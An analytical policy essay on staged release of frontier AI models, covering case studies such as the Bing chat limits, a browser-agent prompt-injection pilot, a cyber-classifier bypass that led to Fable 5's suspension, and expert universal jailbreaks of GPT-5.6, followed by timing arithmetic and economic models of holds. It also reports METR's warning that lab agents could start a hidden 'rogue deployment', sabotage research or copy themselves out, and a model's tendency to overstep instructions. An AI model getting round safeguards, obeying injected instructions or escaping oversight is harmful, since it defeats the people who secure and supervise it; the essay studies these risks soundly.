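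Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to people on a waiting list on 7 February 2023. Within days, users were publishing conversations in which the chatbot had become hostile or declared its love. Microsoft reported that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model and lead it to respond in a tone the company hadn't intended, and that it hadn't fully foreseen people chatting for entertainment. On 17 February it limited each chat to five questions. The fault came from a use Microsoft hadn't planned for, as advocates of iterative deployment would predict, but invited users exposed it within ten days.

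In August 2025 Anthropic gave 1,000 paying subscribers an extension that let its Claude models act in their web browsers. The main danger was prompt injection, in which the model obeys instructions hidden in a web page or email as if they came from the user. In Anthropic's tests, such attacks had succeeded 23.6% of the time without new defences and 11.2% with them. Anthropic opened the extension to more subscribers in November, after it had trained a new model against simulated attacks, improved its filters and hired more experts to test the system with attacks. It is hard to tell how much the pilot contributed, because the 1,000 volunteers probably met very few real attackers. Criminals had little reason to target so small a group.

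### What Project Glasswing taught Anthropic

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), offered them up to $100 million of free use. The partners were to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic promised to publish what it learned, but it designed the project as a defensive campaign, not as a trial of the model.

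It still produced a great deal of evidence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which handles much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

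Anthropic also ran the model over more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and volunteers often maintain. The model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of them:

| Result of the check | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less serious | 493 | 28.1% |
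| Not a real flaw | 165 | 9.4% |

The flaws the model reported were usually real, but its assessments of their severity were often wrong. A laboratory could have learned this by hiring the same firms.

By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious open-source flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. The number of known patches was low partly because the usual deadline for a fix is 90 days and some maintainers patch without announcing it. But a typical serious flaw took two weeks to fix, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic concluded that software security was now limited by checking and repairing flaws rather than by finding them.

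Testing the model alone would not have revealed this, because it depended on how many hours volunteers had to spare. The lesson came from a limited release to about 50 organisations, and it is the sort of lesson about society that Altman has in mind when he says people need time to adapt to a new capability. Anthropic acted on it in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries and promising to shift support gradually from finding flaws to fixing them.

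The project revealed much less about how Mythos Preview would behave with everyone else, since its terms kept the partners to security work.

### Had anyone tried the safeguards?

Anthropic planned to test its new safeguards against cyberattacks on a weaker model first, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). It released that model, Claude Opus 4.7, to the public on 16 April, nine days after announcing Glasswing. Opus 4.7 blocked requests that looked like prohibited or high-risk hacking, and Anthropic had experimented during training with making the model worse at such work. By the time Fable 5 followed on 9 June, an earlier form of the safeguards had been in public use for almost eight weeks.

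This was a sensible use of iterative deployment, and it probably taught Anthropic a good deal about false alarms, because programmers ask Opus many of the same harmless questions they would ask Fable. It was a poorer test of how well the safeguards resisted attack. Opus 4.7 was not especially good at hacking, so the most capable attackers had little reason to try to get past its safeguards, or to reveal a method they could save for a better model. Anthropic also changed the safeguards for Fable 5. It used a new set of classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch each exchange for signs of misuse, and set them to block many more borderline requests than in any earlier launch.

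Glasswing couldn't fill that gap. Its partners needed the abilities that Fable 5's classifiers would block, so they used a model without those classifiers. Their work therefore couldn't reveal ways to bypass the classifiers or cases where the classifiers blocked legitimate work.

Anthropic could still have gathered some evidence about safeguards from a release without them. With the partners' permission, it could have run the classifiers silently on their requests and recorded which ones would have been blocked. Nearly all of those requests were legitimate security work, so almost every flag would have been a false alarm that Anthropic could use for tuning. The trial would not have shown how attackers reword a request after each refusal, because the partners would never have seen a refusal. It would also have missed ordinary programmers whose debugging looks suspicious. Evidence about either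 group has to come from people using the model with its safeguards on.

Customers with early access tried Fable 5 before its launch, and by launch day Anthropic had enough early data to estimate that the safeguards would leave more than 95% of sessions unaffected. Outside testers looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and especially for universal ones that work for a wide range of harmful requests. A bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but Britain's AISI made progress towards one in a brief first session.

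It is less clear how long outsiders had the finished safeguards. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release of such a model and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later it judged its own safeguards ready. These statements are hard to reconcile unless Anthropic was waiting for the last test results, in which case outsiders can't have had much time with the final version.

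### Fable 5's three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

The letter gave no details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government had received a report of this.

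Anthropic argued that the bypass was trivial. Weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight that it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests that were similar to dangerous ones, and it said Amazon's method fell into this harmless group. It also said that treating any such bypass as grounds for a recall would essentially stop every developer from releasing new models. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, though outsiders can check the comparison with other models. It reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tested the old and new safeguards, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

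During the suspension, Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, although users had already complained in the first three days that the safeguards were too broad. Anthropic had begun storing all Fable 5 requests for 30 days, so it could have tested the new classifier on real requests from those three days while the model was offline. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce.

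Thousands of hours of testing missed the bypass, but general release may not have been needed to find it. The method was found by professional researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business was a founding partner in Glasswing. Anthropic had given Amazon, one of the companies best placed to find the bypass, a version of the model without the safeguards. If the Glasswing partners had received Fable 5 alongside Mythos 5 two or three weeks before the public did, Amazon might well have reported the problem privately. Anthropic hasn't said when Amazon's researchers found the bypass, and if they found it before launch, the case for general release is weaker still.

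Ordinary users complained about false alarms, which experts probing for weaknesses tend not to notice. Three days was enough time to collect many complaints but very little time to detect anything slower to appear.

The most lasting changes were to procedure. Anthropic promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, opened a channel for researchers to report jailbreaks, and set up a team to watch it around the clock. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale that would score jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into real attacks, and how easily others could discover them. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* adds that Anthropic had reportedly agreed, in a letter from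 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, to notify the government of malicious activity.

### GPT-5.6's thirteen days

OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was offline. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that the White House's cyber and science offices asked the company to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners, the first such request before a launch. A source told Axios that the government acted because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve it. Quartz (2026) reported that CAISI evaluated the model and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer the agency's questions. Limiting the release to approved partners went further than the voluntary testing scheme in the president's executive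 order of 2 June.

OpenAI complied and began the preview on 26 June, but in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) it objected to making such a process the long-term default, because it "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". Sol is the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models. Delaying its wider release also had a safety drawback, because OpenAI's tests suggested that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and most defenders had to go without it during the delay. OpenAI didn't argue that the hold would keep it from learning from use, and it presented the preview as a chance to see whether legitimate users could do normal work without the safeguards interrupting.

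OpenAI had limited access before a launch in the past, and had collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before it released GPT-5.5. This time, a government also had a say in who got access.

The preview shared some of Glasswing's weakness as a test of safeguards. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, approved organisations could also get versions with relaxed safeguards. Any that chose those versions would have met fewer of the interruptions that OpenAI wanted to hear about. The preview was available through OpenAI's developer interface and its coding tool, Codex, but ordinary ChatGPT users had to wait.

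General release came on 9 July. OpenAI credited the preview partners with helping to strengthen the safeguards, but announced no change to the models. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), from 26 June, and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from 9 July, also suggest that the models stayed the same. They contain identical scores on health questions and identical forecasts from replayed conversations, though this could also mean that OpenAI didn't run those tests again. Both cards mention the model's greater tendency to overstep its instructions, so OpenAI knew of that fault before the preview and still released the model with it. A similar fault helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

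In the opening summary of the July card, but not in June's, OpenAI wrote that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and that users can retry a blocked request on a weaker model. OpenAI may have tightened the safeguards during the preview, or may only have described them more fully. If it tightened them, the preview ended with more interruptions for legitimate users, although OpenAI had hoped to learn how to reduce them.

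Red-teamers seem to have contributed more than partners. Four private organisations began attacking the safeguards on 3 June and continued for more than a month, into the preview. Before the general release, OpenAI dealt with everything they found. It also used over 700,000 hours of computing on automated attacks. The best universal jailbreak this found initially let the model complete 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of hacking exercises. After further work on the safeguards, the model completed none.

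AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours, and the jailbroken model seemed to keep its full ability. OpenAI worked to block each one AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones. AISI had help that no criminal would get, including the exact wording of OpenAI's rules, the reasoning of the system that reviews suspicious conversations, and instant notice of what the classifiers had flagged. Even so, a few experts defeated safeguards that had survived OpenAI's own best automated attack.

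This discovery did not depend on the government's approved list, and OpenAI could have continued red-teaming after a general release. But because of the thirteen days, outsiders finished a long round of testing and OpenAI made its repairs before the public could try the same attacks.

### Seven releases side by side

| Release | First users | Time before the next step | What came to light | What the developer changed |
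|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Anyone, with smaller versions only | Nine months in all | Larger versions were little more convincing | Nothing reported in the model |
| DALL-E 2, 2022 | Invited users | Over three months | More examples of known bias | Filters and the range of people shown |
| Bing chat, 2023 | People from a waiting list | Ten days to the first limit | Long chats went wrong | Length of chats |
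| Claude in the browser, 2025 | 1,000 subscribers | Three months | Little that Anthropic attributed to users | New model, better filters |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | About 50 organisations | Eight weeks | Thousands of software flaws, and too few people to fix them | More partners, more help with repairs |
| Fable 5, 2026 | The public | Three days, then a 19-day suspension | A bypass and many false alarms | Stricter classifier |
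| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Government-approved partners | 13 days | Jailbreaks, mainly found by hired or official testers | Safeguards |

Each group's findings depended on how it used the model. Software companies found software flaws, testers assigned to break the safeguards did so, and people chatting for fun found out what happens in overly long conversations. Adding a different kind of user would have helped more than adding more of the same. For Fable 5, the missing group was a skilled security team with access to the safeguarded version.

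Most of the changes that followed were quick and made to the systems around the model. Microsoft shortened chats, and OpenAI and Anthropic adjusted filters, without waiting to train a successor. The speed of these fixes supports iterative deployment, but it supports a short hold equally well, because developers could make such fixes during one.

These cases can't show whether staging made anyone safer, because none has a comparison group. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 come closest to a natural comparison, since they appeared a month apart with similar hacking ability. On ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, OpenAI listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.5% and Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards, at 78%. Fable 5 was released to everybody at once and the government pulled it after three days, while GPT-5.6 went through a preview and stayed on sale.

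The preview of GPT-5.6 may have done more to give officials confidence in the model than to strengthen its safeguards. On Anthropic's draft scale, AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 would score far higher for breadth than Amazon's bypass of Fable 5, though perhaps lower for how easily others could find them. The government allowed the release of GPT-5.6 even though AISI expected to find more jailbreaks. By then officials had tested the model themselves and knew what they were approving, whereas they learned of the Fable 5 bypass only after that model's launch.

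Developers also chose which releases to stage, usually the ones that worried them, and most of the published findings are their own. RUSI's commentary criticizes companies for still setting access terms case by case, and says that security researchers often don't know what kind of access they have or how freely they may test. This makes stages hard to compare, even within the same company.

Without running an experiment, a developer could make a modest improvement by publishing, for each launch, how many serious faults it learned of from its own staff, outside testers, early customers and the public, with the date of each first report. Developers already receive those reports, and the dates alone would show whether Amazon found its bypass before or after 9 June.

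## Does a hold lose the feedback or only delay it?

Every release hold delays what a developer learns from public use of a model, but late feedback can still be useful. If it comes before the developer settles the design of the next model, the hold has only delayed it. If it comes afterwards, the next model may repeat the same mistakes, and only the model after that benefits. If the developer never releases the held model, the feedback is lost.

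### When a lesson arrives in time

Suppose a developer finishes a model on day 0 and a hold lasts *T* days. After release, the developer needs *L* days to notice a failure, understand it and work out a remedy. It settles the design of the successor on day *C*. The lesson reaches the successor if:

*T* + *L* < *C*

If *C* = 60 and *L* = 20, the developer learns the lesson on day 20 without a hold. A 30-day hold delays it to day 50, 10 days before the next design is settled, and a 90-day hold delays it to day 110, 50 days after. If the developer settles a new design every 60 days, the lesson can first be used in the design of day 120, so one generation of models is built without it.

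Companies don't publish *C*, but 60 days may be too high for the largest ones. OpenAI put GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on general sale between 9 July and 17 November 2026, about 65 days apart on average, and it must have settled each design some time before the launch.

*L* varies much more. OpenAI needed about three days to see that GPT-4o was flattering people, but almost three years to publish figures on emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With *C* at 60 days, lessons of different speeds would arrive as follows:

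| Time to learn (*L*) | No hold | 30-day hold | 90-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Day 3, in time | Day 33, in time | Day 93, too late |
| 20 days | Day 20, in time | Day 50, in time | Day 110, too late |
| 45 days | Day 45, in time | Day 75, too late | Day 135, too late |
| 180 days | Day 180, too late | Day 210, too late | Day 270, too late |

A 30-day hold changes the outcome only for lessons that take between 30 and 60 days to learn. Quicker lessons still arrive in time for the successor, and slower ones would have been too late even without a hold. If the hold is as long as *C*, every lesson from general release comes too late. The objection to holds is therefore much stronger against a 90-day hold than a 30-day one, by more than the threefold difference in length suggests.

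The formula is too pessimistic in one way, because it assumes the developer settles the successor's whole design at once. Developers can change filters and standing instructions up to launch day and after it. Suppose the developer finishes the successor on day *D*, and the same rule holds it for *T* days. The developer then has until day *D* + *T* to improve the successor's safeguards, and the lesson arrives on day *T* + *L*. The *T* cancels, so the lesson is in time if *L* < *D*, as it would be with no hold. A hold of equal length on every model therefore doesn't make lessons about safeguards miss the next launch. It can do so only for lessons that the developer has to build into training.

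The *T* also cancels if the rule delays the successor's training by the same hold. The deadline moves from *C* to *C* + *T*, and the condition becomes *L* < *C*. With a 90-day hold, the lesson still arrives on day 110, but the developer settles the design on day 150, so it has 40 days to spare, the same as with no hold. The public gets every model later, but when the condition is met, the lessons still arrive before the next design is settled. This works only for developers under the rule, and a competitor outside it would gain 90 days with each generation.

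### How far the laboratory moves meanwhile

A late lesson is less useful if the newest model has changed a lot in the meantime. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, gives a rough idea of how much it has changed. METR published new measurements for public models in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's earlier fit gave about 129 days, or a little over four months, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

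At the newer rate, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so it grows by about 21% in one month and 78% in three. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the company's newest model would be able to finish tasks that take a person about 48 hours after a one-month hold and 71 hours after a three-month hold.

The ratios are more reliable than the hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10% error in the doubling time would put the three-month ratio between about 1.7 and 1.9.

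The ratio applies less clearly to ordinary work. METR's trend comes mostly from software tasks with answers that a program can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on that trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicted. If Naam is right, a held model and its successor would seem fairly similar to most users, and lessons about everyday use would mostly still apply after a three-month delay. But METR's trend is probably the better guide to some of the abilities that make governments want holds, such as hacking, because a hacker can check whether an attack worked.

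Companies may also be improving their models faster. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with 80% of the acceleration tentatively credited to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 times when the estimate includes other companies' models.

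Faster research probably brings *C* forward. If *C* fell from 60 days to 30, a 30-day hold that had been harmless for most quick lessons would become too long for all of them. A held model can cause some of this speedup, because the company can use it to build the successor during the hold.

### Internal use continues during a hold

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by METR in January 2025, raises a more basic objection to relying on checks before release. Crash tests make sense for cars because the danger begins when people drive them, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still in the laboratory. METR gives three ways this could happen. Thieves could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model in secret, or the model could pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's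 computers. The third could happen even during training.

The risk of theft is especially hard to undo, because even after a company stops using a model, somebody can steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them. METR pointed out that governments require strong security from laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens long before anyone uses the results, and it wanted something similar for AI. It recommended testing for dangerous abilities before wide internal use, securing the weights before developing a stronger model, and protecting whistleblowers. It still considered tests before release necessary.

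A release hold does nothing about these dangers, and it lengthens the period of purely internal use. METR assessed how serious they were in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and information about how staff used them. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't have made it very hard to stop, but METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

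Defenders of holds can answer that internal use also supplies feedback, and this argument has become stronger as staff use has grown. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customers' prices. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) illustrates the gap between staff and customer use with a 36-hour research run that uses 31 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A customer using a $200 monthly plan to its limit would use about 3 million in the same time. Staff therefore probably meet the failures of very long tasks before the public does, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. For failures of this kind, the developer may lose little feedback during a hold.

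Outsiders lose more from a hold. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes only public models, and measuring one typically takes at least one or two weeks, so people who follow METR's chart see a held model only after the hold ends. Even without mandatory holds, the companies' internal models are already well ahead of public ones. Metavert reports that, for early 2026, METR put the time horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours and that of internal models at 16 hours or more. At 80% reliability, the figures were about 1.5 hours and 3 to 4 hours. If horizons double every 129 days, the companies' lead would be four to six months based on the 80% figures and at least about 54 days based on the others, with wide uncertainty in both.

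One model's history fits that range. An early version of Mythos Preview, with a horizon of about 17 hours, was in wide use inside Anthropic from 24 February. The public first got a model of that class 105 days later, on 9 June, by which time the horizon of the newest models would have nearly doubled. A 30-day hold would add modestly to such a gap, and it might add nothing if the company could do its own testing during the hold.

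Companies also have a reason to like the gap. Liberty quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, calling Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while it wasn't generally available. Having it early let OpenAI move some plans forward from mid-2027 to its autumn developer conference. A company that can keep using its best model during a hold loses sales but keeps that advantage, and customers who compete with it can't catch up.

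Voluntary inspection only partly makes up for what outsiders lose. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its October assessment, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR let each company withdraw silently, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither well supported nor very relevant. But METR tied that exercise to companies and dates rather than to launches, so it could repeat the exercise during a hold. METR wants the whole industry to adopt such assessments. If companies couldn't opt out, this would help outsiders more than a shorter hold would.

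Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a law that would stop a company from using a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one for a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, proposes adding a requirement that the public have the model for at least 90 days before the company uses it to help build its successor.

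On the timeline, Patel's rule would delay the successor until there had been time to learn from public use, so a release hold would postpone the next model without depriving it of those lessons. But a company could settle much of the successor's design with an older model's help. The rule would also reward releasing a dangerous model, since the company couldn't otherwise use that model for its most valuable work. Amodei's version doesn't create that incentive, but it doesn't produce any public evidence either.

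### Lessons that nobody collects

Some models may never reach the public. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported concerns that more than two dozen sources described. According to Parekh's summary, many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable internal models. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, or whether to train them at all.

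If a company abandons a model, the missing feedback hardly matters, because nobody needs to know how the public would have used it. A model that the company keeps for its own research is more worrying. It would help build successors and could pass on faults to them, even though only the company's staff had ever used it. Iterative deployment can't solve this problem, because the company itself has decided that public use is too dangerous, and abolishing mandatory holds wouldn't reverse that decision.

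A mandatory hold could also end this way, depending on how it works. With a fixed hold of 90 days on every model, launches stay as far apart as before, so each model is still the company's best product for several weeks, and the company has a reason to release it. With an open-ended review, a model can wait so long that the company finishes a better one. The company may then withdraw the older model and submit the newer one, and the public will never use the older model.

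### Can a place that waits learn from one that doesn't?

A hold in one country doesn't stop people elsewhere from using the model. Europe has sometimes received models late, mostly for reasons that had little to do with dangerous capabilities. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% in the European Union and 7% in the United Kingdom.

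GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law, which limits training on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced greater barriers than those that handle only text. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, although the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period and weren't yet enforceable. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest share of the four companies.

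The delays rarely affected the model that ranked highest at the time. Britain never had to wait for it. The EU did once, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached the web app there 71 days late, though European developers could build on the model from the same day as Americans. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies didn't delay or withhold any publicly released model in Europe. John Lidiard, one of the study's authors, still told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should consider the risk of delay.

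A region that gets a model late might benefit from what the developer learns elsewhere. If Anthropic had needed 20 days to learn something about Claude 3 Opus from American users of the app, it would have known it 51 days before Europeans could use the app. Europeans could then have benefited from the lesson while Americans bore the risk. GovAI studied how often delays happened and why, so its results can't show whether late users got a safer product. American use also wouldn't reveal some failures, such as wrong answers about German tenancy law or poor advice in Polish.

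A region that waits alone benefits when its hold is longer than *L*. With *L* at 20 days, even a 30-day European hold would give Anthropic time to fix problems found by American users before the model reached Europe, and a 90-day hold would allow time for lessons that took much longer to learn. Neither hold would delay the lessons for the next model, because the company would still be learning from use in America.

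If every country waits, this advantage disappears and the full *T* + *L* applies again. With the same 90-day hold that gave Europe a well-tested product, the lessons would arrive 50 days after the developer had settled the successor's design. Each government does best if another goes first, a familiar result in economic models of waiting. The earliest users may therefore be people who live under the weakest rules.

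An American hold would make almost everyone wait, because most of the leading developers are American and the government can stop them from serving foreigners, as it did with Fable 5. GovAI now thinks that American national security concerns may be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation. A hold that applied only to customers in the United States would still allow evidence to come from use in other countries, but Congress seems very unlikely to ask Americans to wait while foreigners use an American company's best model.

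## When is it better to wait, to test on a few users or to release?

A regulator can make everyone wait for a new AI model, let a few people use it first, or let everyone use it immediately. Four formal economic models of this choice lead to different recommendations. They differ mainly in their assumptions about how society finds out that a technology is harmful and whether people can stop using it once they know.

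### If time reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors that can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have very harmful uses, and they call discovering this a disaster. After a disaster, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. For example, schools may be unable to give up chatbots even after it is clear that chatbots harm learning.

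Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. If µ is the estimated chance that a disaster is coming, and λ is how quickly it would show itself if it were, µ changes over time at the rate:

dµ/dt = −λµ(1 − µ)

In the numerical example, the estimated probability that a disaster is coming (µ) starts at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive (λ = 0.05). The estimate drops to 13% after 10 years without a disaster and to 3% after 40.

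A sector should switch when what it gains now exceeds what it expects to lose in a disaster:

α*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > µλη [*Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (*D* − α)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ)]

*Q*ₒ and *Q*ₙ are the quality of the old and new technologies, *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ are their growth rates, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. *D* is the damage a disaster does in the sector, η is the chance that the sector can't switch back, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. The first term in the brackets is the old output the sector would lose for good, and the second is the amount by which the continuing damage exceeds what the new technology produces.

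The least dangerous sectors therefore switch first. Acemoglu and Lensman set η at one half and let the damage range from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, the first sectors switch after about 18 years and the last after a little over 40. If the new technology grows at 3.8%, the first sectors switch after about nine years, but the last wait almost 60. Faster growth makes the technology more useful early on, but later it mostly raises the damage from a disaster. Companies left to themselves switch too soon, because they bear only part of the damage.

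This model supports waiting more than the other three do, but it offers little support for a short release hold. With these numbers, 90 days without a disaster lowers the estimate from 20% to 19.8%. A hold of that length is worth having only if people learn far more from testing during it than they would from the passage of time alone.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology. They do this for simplicity, and argue that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. They leave to future work the possibility that early adoption speeds up learning, which is the main argument for iterative deployment.

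### If only use reveals it

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes the opposite, that harms become apparent only when people use AI. He argues that the need to learn then generally favours faster adoption, and more strongly if adoption can be reversed. Economic Policy's summary of the argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as harms that are hard to judge before a product is on the market.

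In education, for example, researchers can test in a laboratory whether a chatbot can do students' homework, but they can't easily test what happens once teachers change their assignments and students change how they study. Gans accepts that testing works better for products that behave the same way in and out of the laboratory, such as medicines and building materials.

In Gans's 2024 conference draft, there are two periods and a single planner, who chooses the share *x* of possible use to allow in the first. Use brings a benefit *b* per period, and if the AI is harmful it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The chance that the first period exposes a harmful AI is equal to *x*. Full release always exposes it, and a release to 5% of users exposes it 5% of the time. If no harm appears, the planner lowers the estimated chance of harm from µ to:

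µ(1 − *x*)/[µ(1 − *x*) + 1 − µ]

If the estimated probability of harm is 20%, a 5% release in which no harm appears lowers it only to 19.2%. Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which testing finds any existing harm with a fixed probability and no release is necessary. If tests find existing harm half the time and have found none, the estimate drops from 20% to 11.1%.

Suppose that the planner can withdraw the AI after the first period. Full release is then better than never using it if:

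*b* − µ*d* + δ(1 − µ)*b* > 0

The first two terms are the benefit and expected damage of the first period. The last is the benefit of the second, which the planner collects only if the AI turns out to be harmless, and δ is a discount factor that makes later benefits count for less. Rearranging gives:

µ < (1 + δ)*b*/(*d* + δ*b*)

Gans's draft mistakenly has *d* − δ*b* in the denominator, but the expression he derives the rule from gives *d* + δ*b*. If *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and δ = 0.9, the correct limit on the chance of harm is 39%, while the printed rule gives 61%. At a 50% chance of harm, a planner following the printed rule would choose full release despite an expected loss of 0.55.

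Even with the correct sign, following the rule can mean releasing an AI that the planner expects to do more harm than good at first. With these numbers, this happens when the chance of harm is between 25% and 39%, because the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period to learn whether the AI is safe to use in the second.

If people can't stop using the AI, Gans advises a planner who expects a net benefit to release it to fewer people at first, while a planner who expects a net loss may still want to release it to some people in order to learn. Learning in the laboratory never gives a planner a reason to release sooner.

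### A worked example

In this example, *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and δ = 0.9, as before, and the chance of harm is 20%. A value of 0 means nobody ever uses the AI, and a value of 1 is the benefit of everyone using a harmless AI for one period. In the second period, the planner releases the AI to everyone unless harm has been found.

| First period | Value if people can stop using it | Value if they can't |
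|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Release to 5%, which always exposes harm | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Hold, with tests that find harm half the time | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Release to 5%, which exposes harm 5% of the time | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Hold, with nothing learned | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Full release brings an expected net benefit of 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2 in the first period. If people can stop using the AI, the second period adds 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, because the planner keeps a harmless AI and withdraws a harmful one. If they can't stop, the second period repeats the first and adds 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

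The fully informative 5% trial yields only 0.01 in the first period, a twentieth of the 0.2 from a full release, but it gives the planner the same information for the second period. If people can't stop using the AI, the trial's users remain exposed to a harmful one, which lowers the trial's expected value by about 0.03. A hold yields nothing in the first period. If its tests miss half of the harmful cases, the second period yields 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.1 × 3) = 0.45, where 0.1 is the chance of releasing a harmful AI and 3 is the net loss it causes.

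Full release is the best choice in the reversible case because more people benefit sooner. But the planner learns no more from it than from the trial, and its expected damage in the first period is 20 times as high (0.8 against 0.04). So even in this case, the example gives no safety reason to prefer full release to the small trial.

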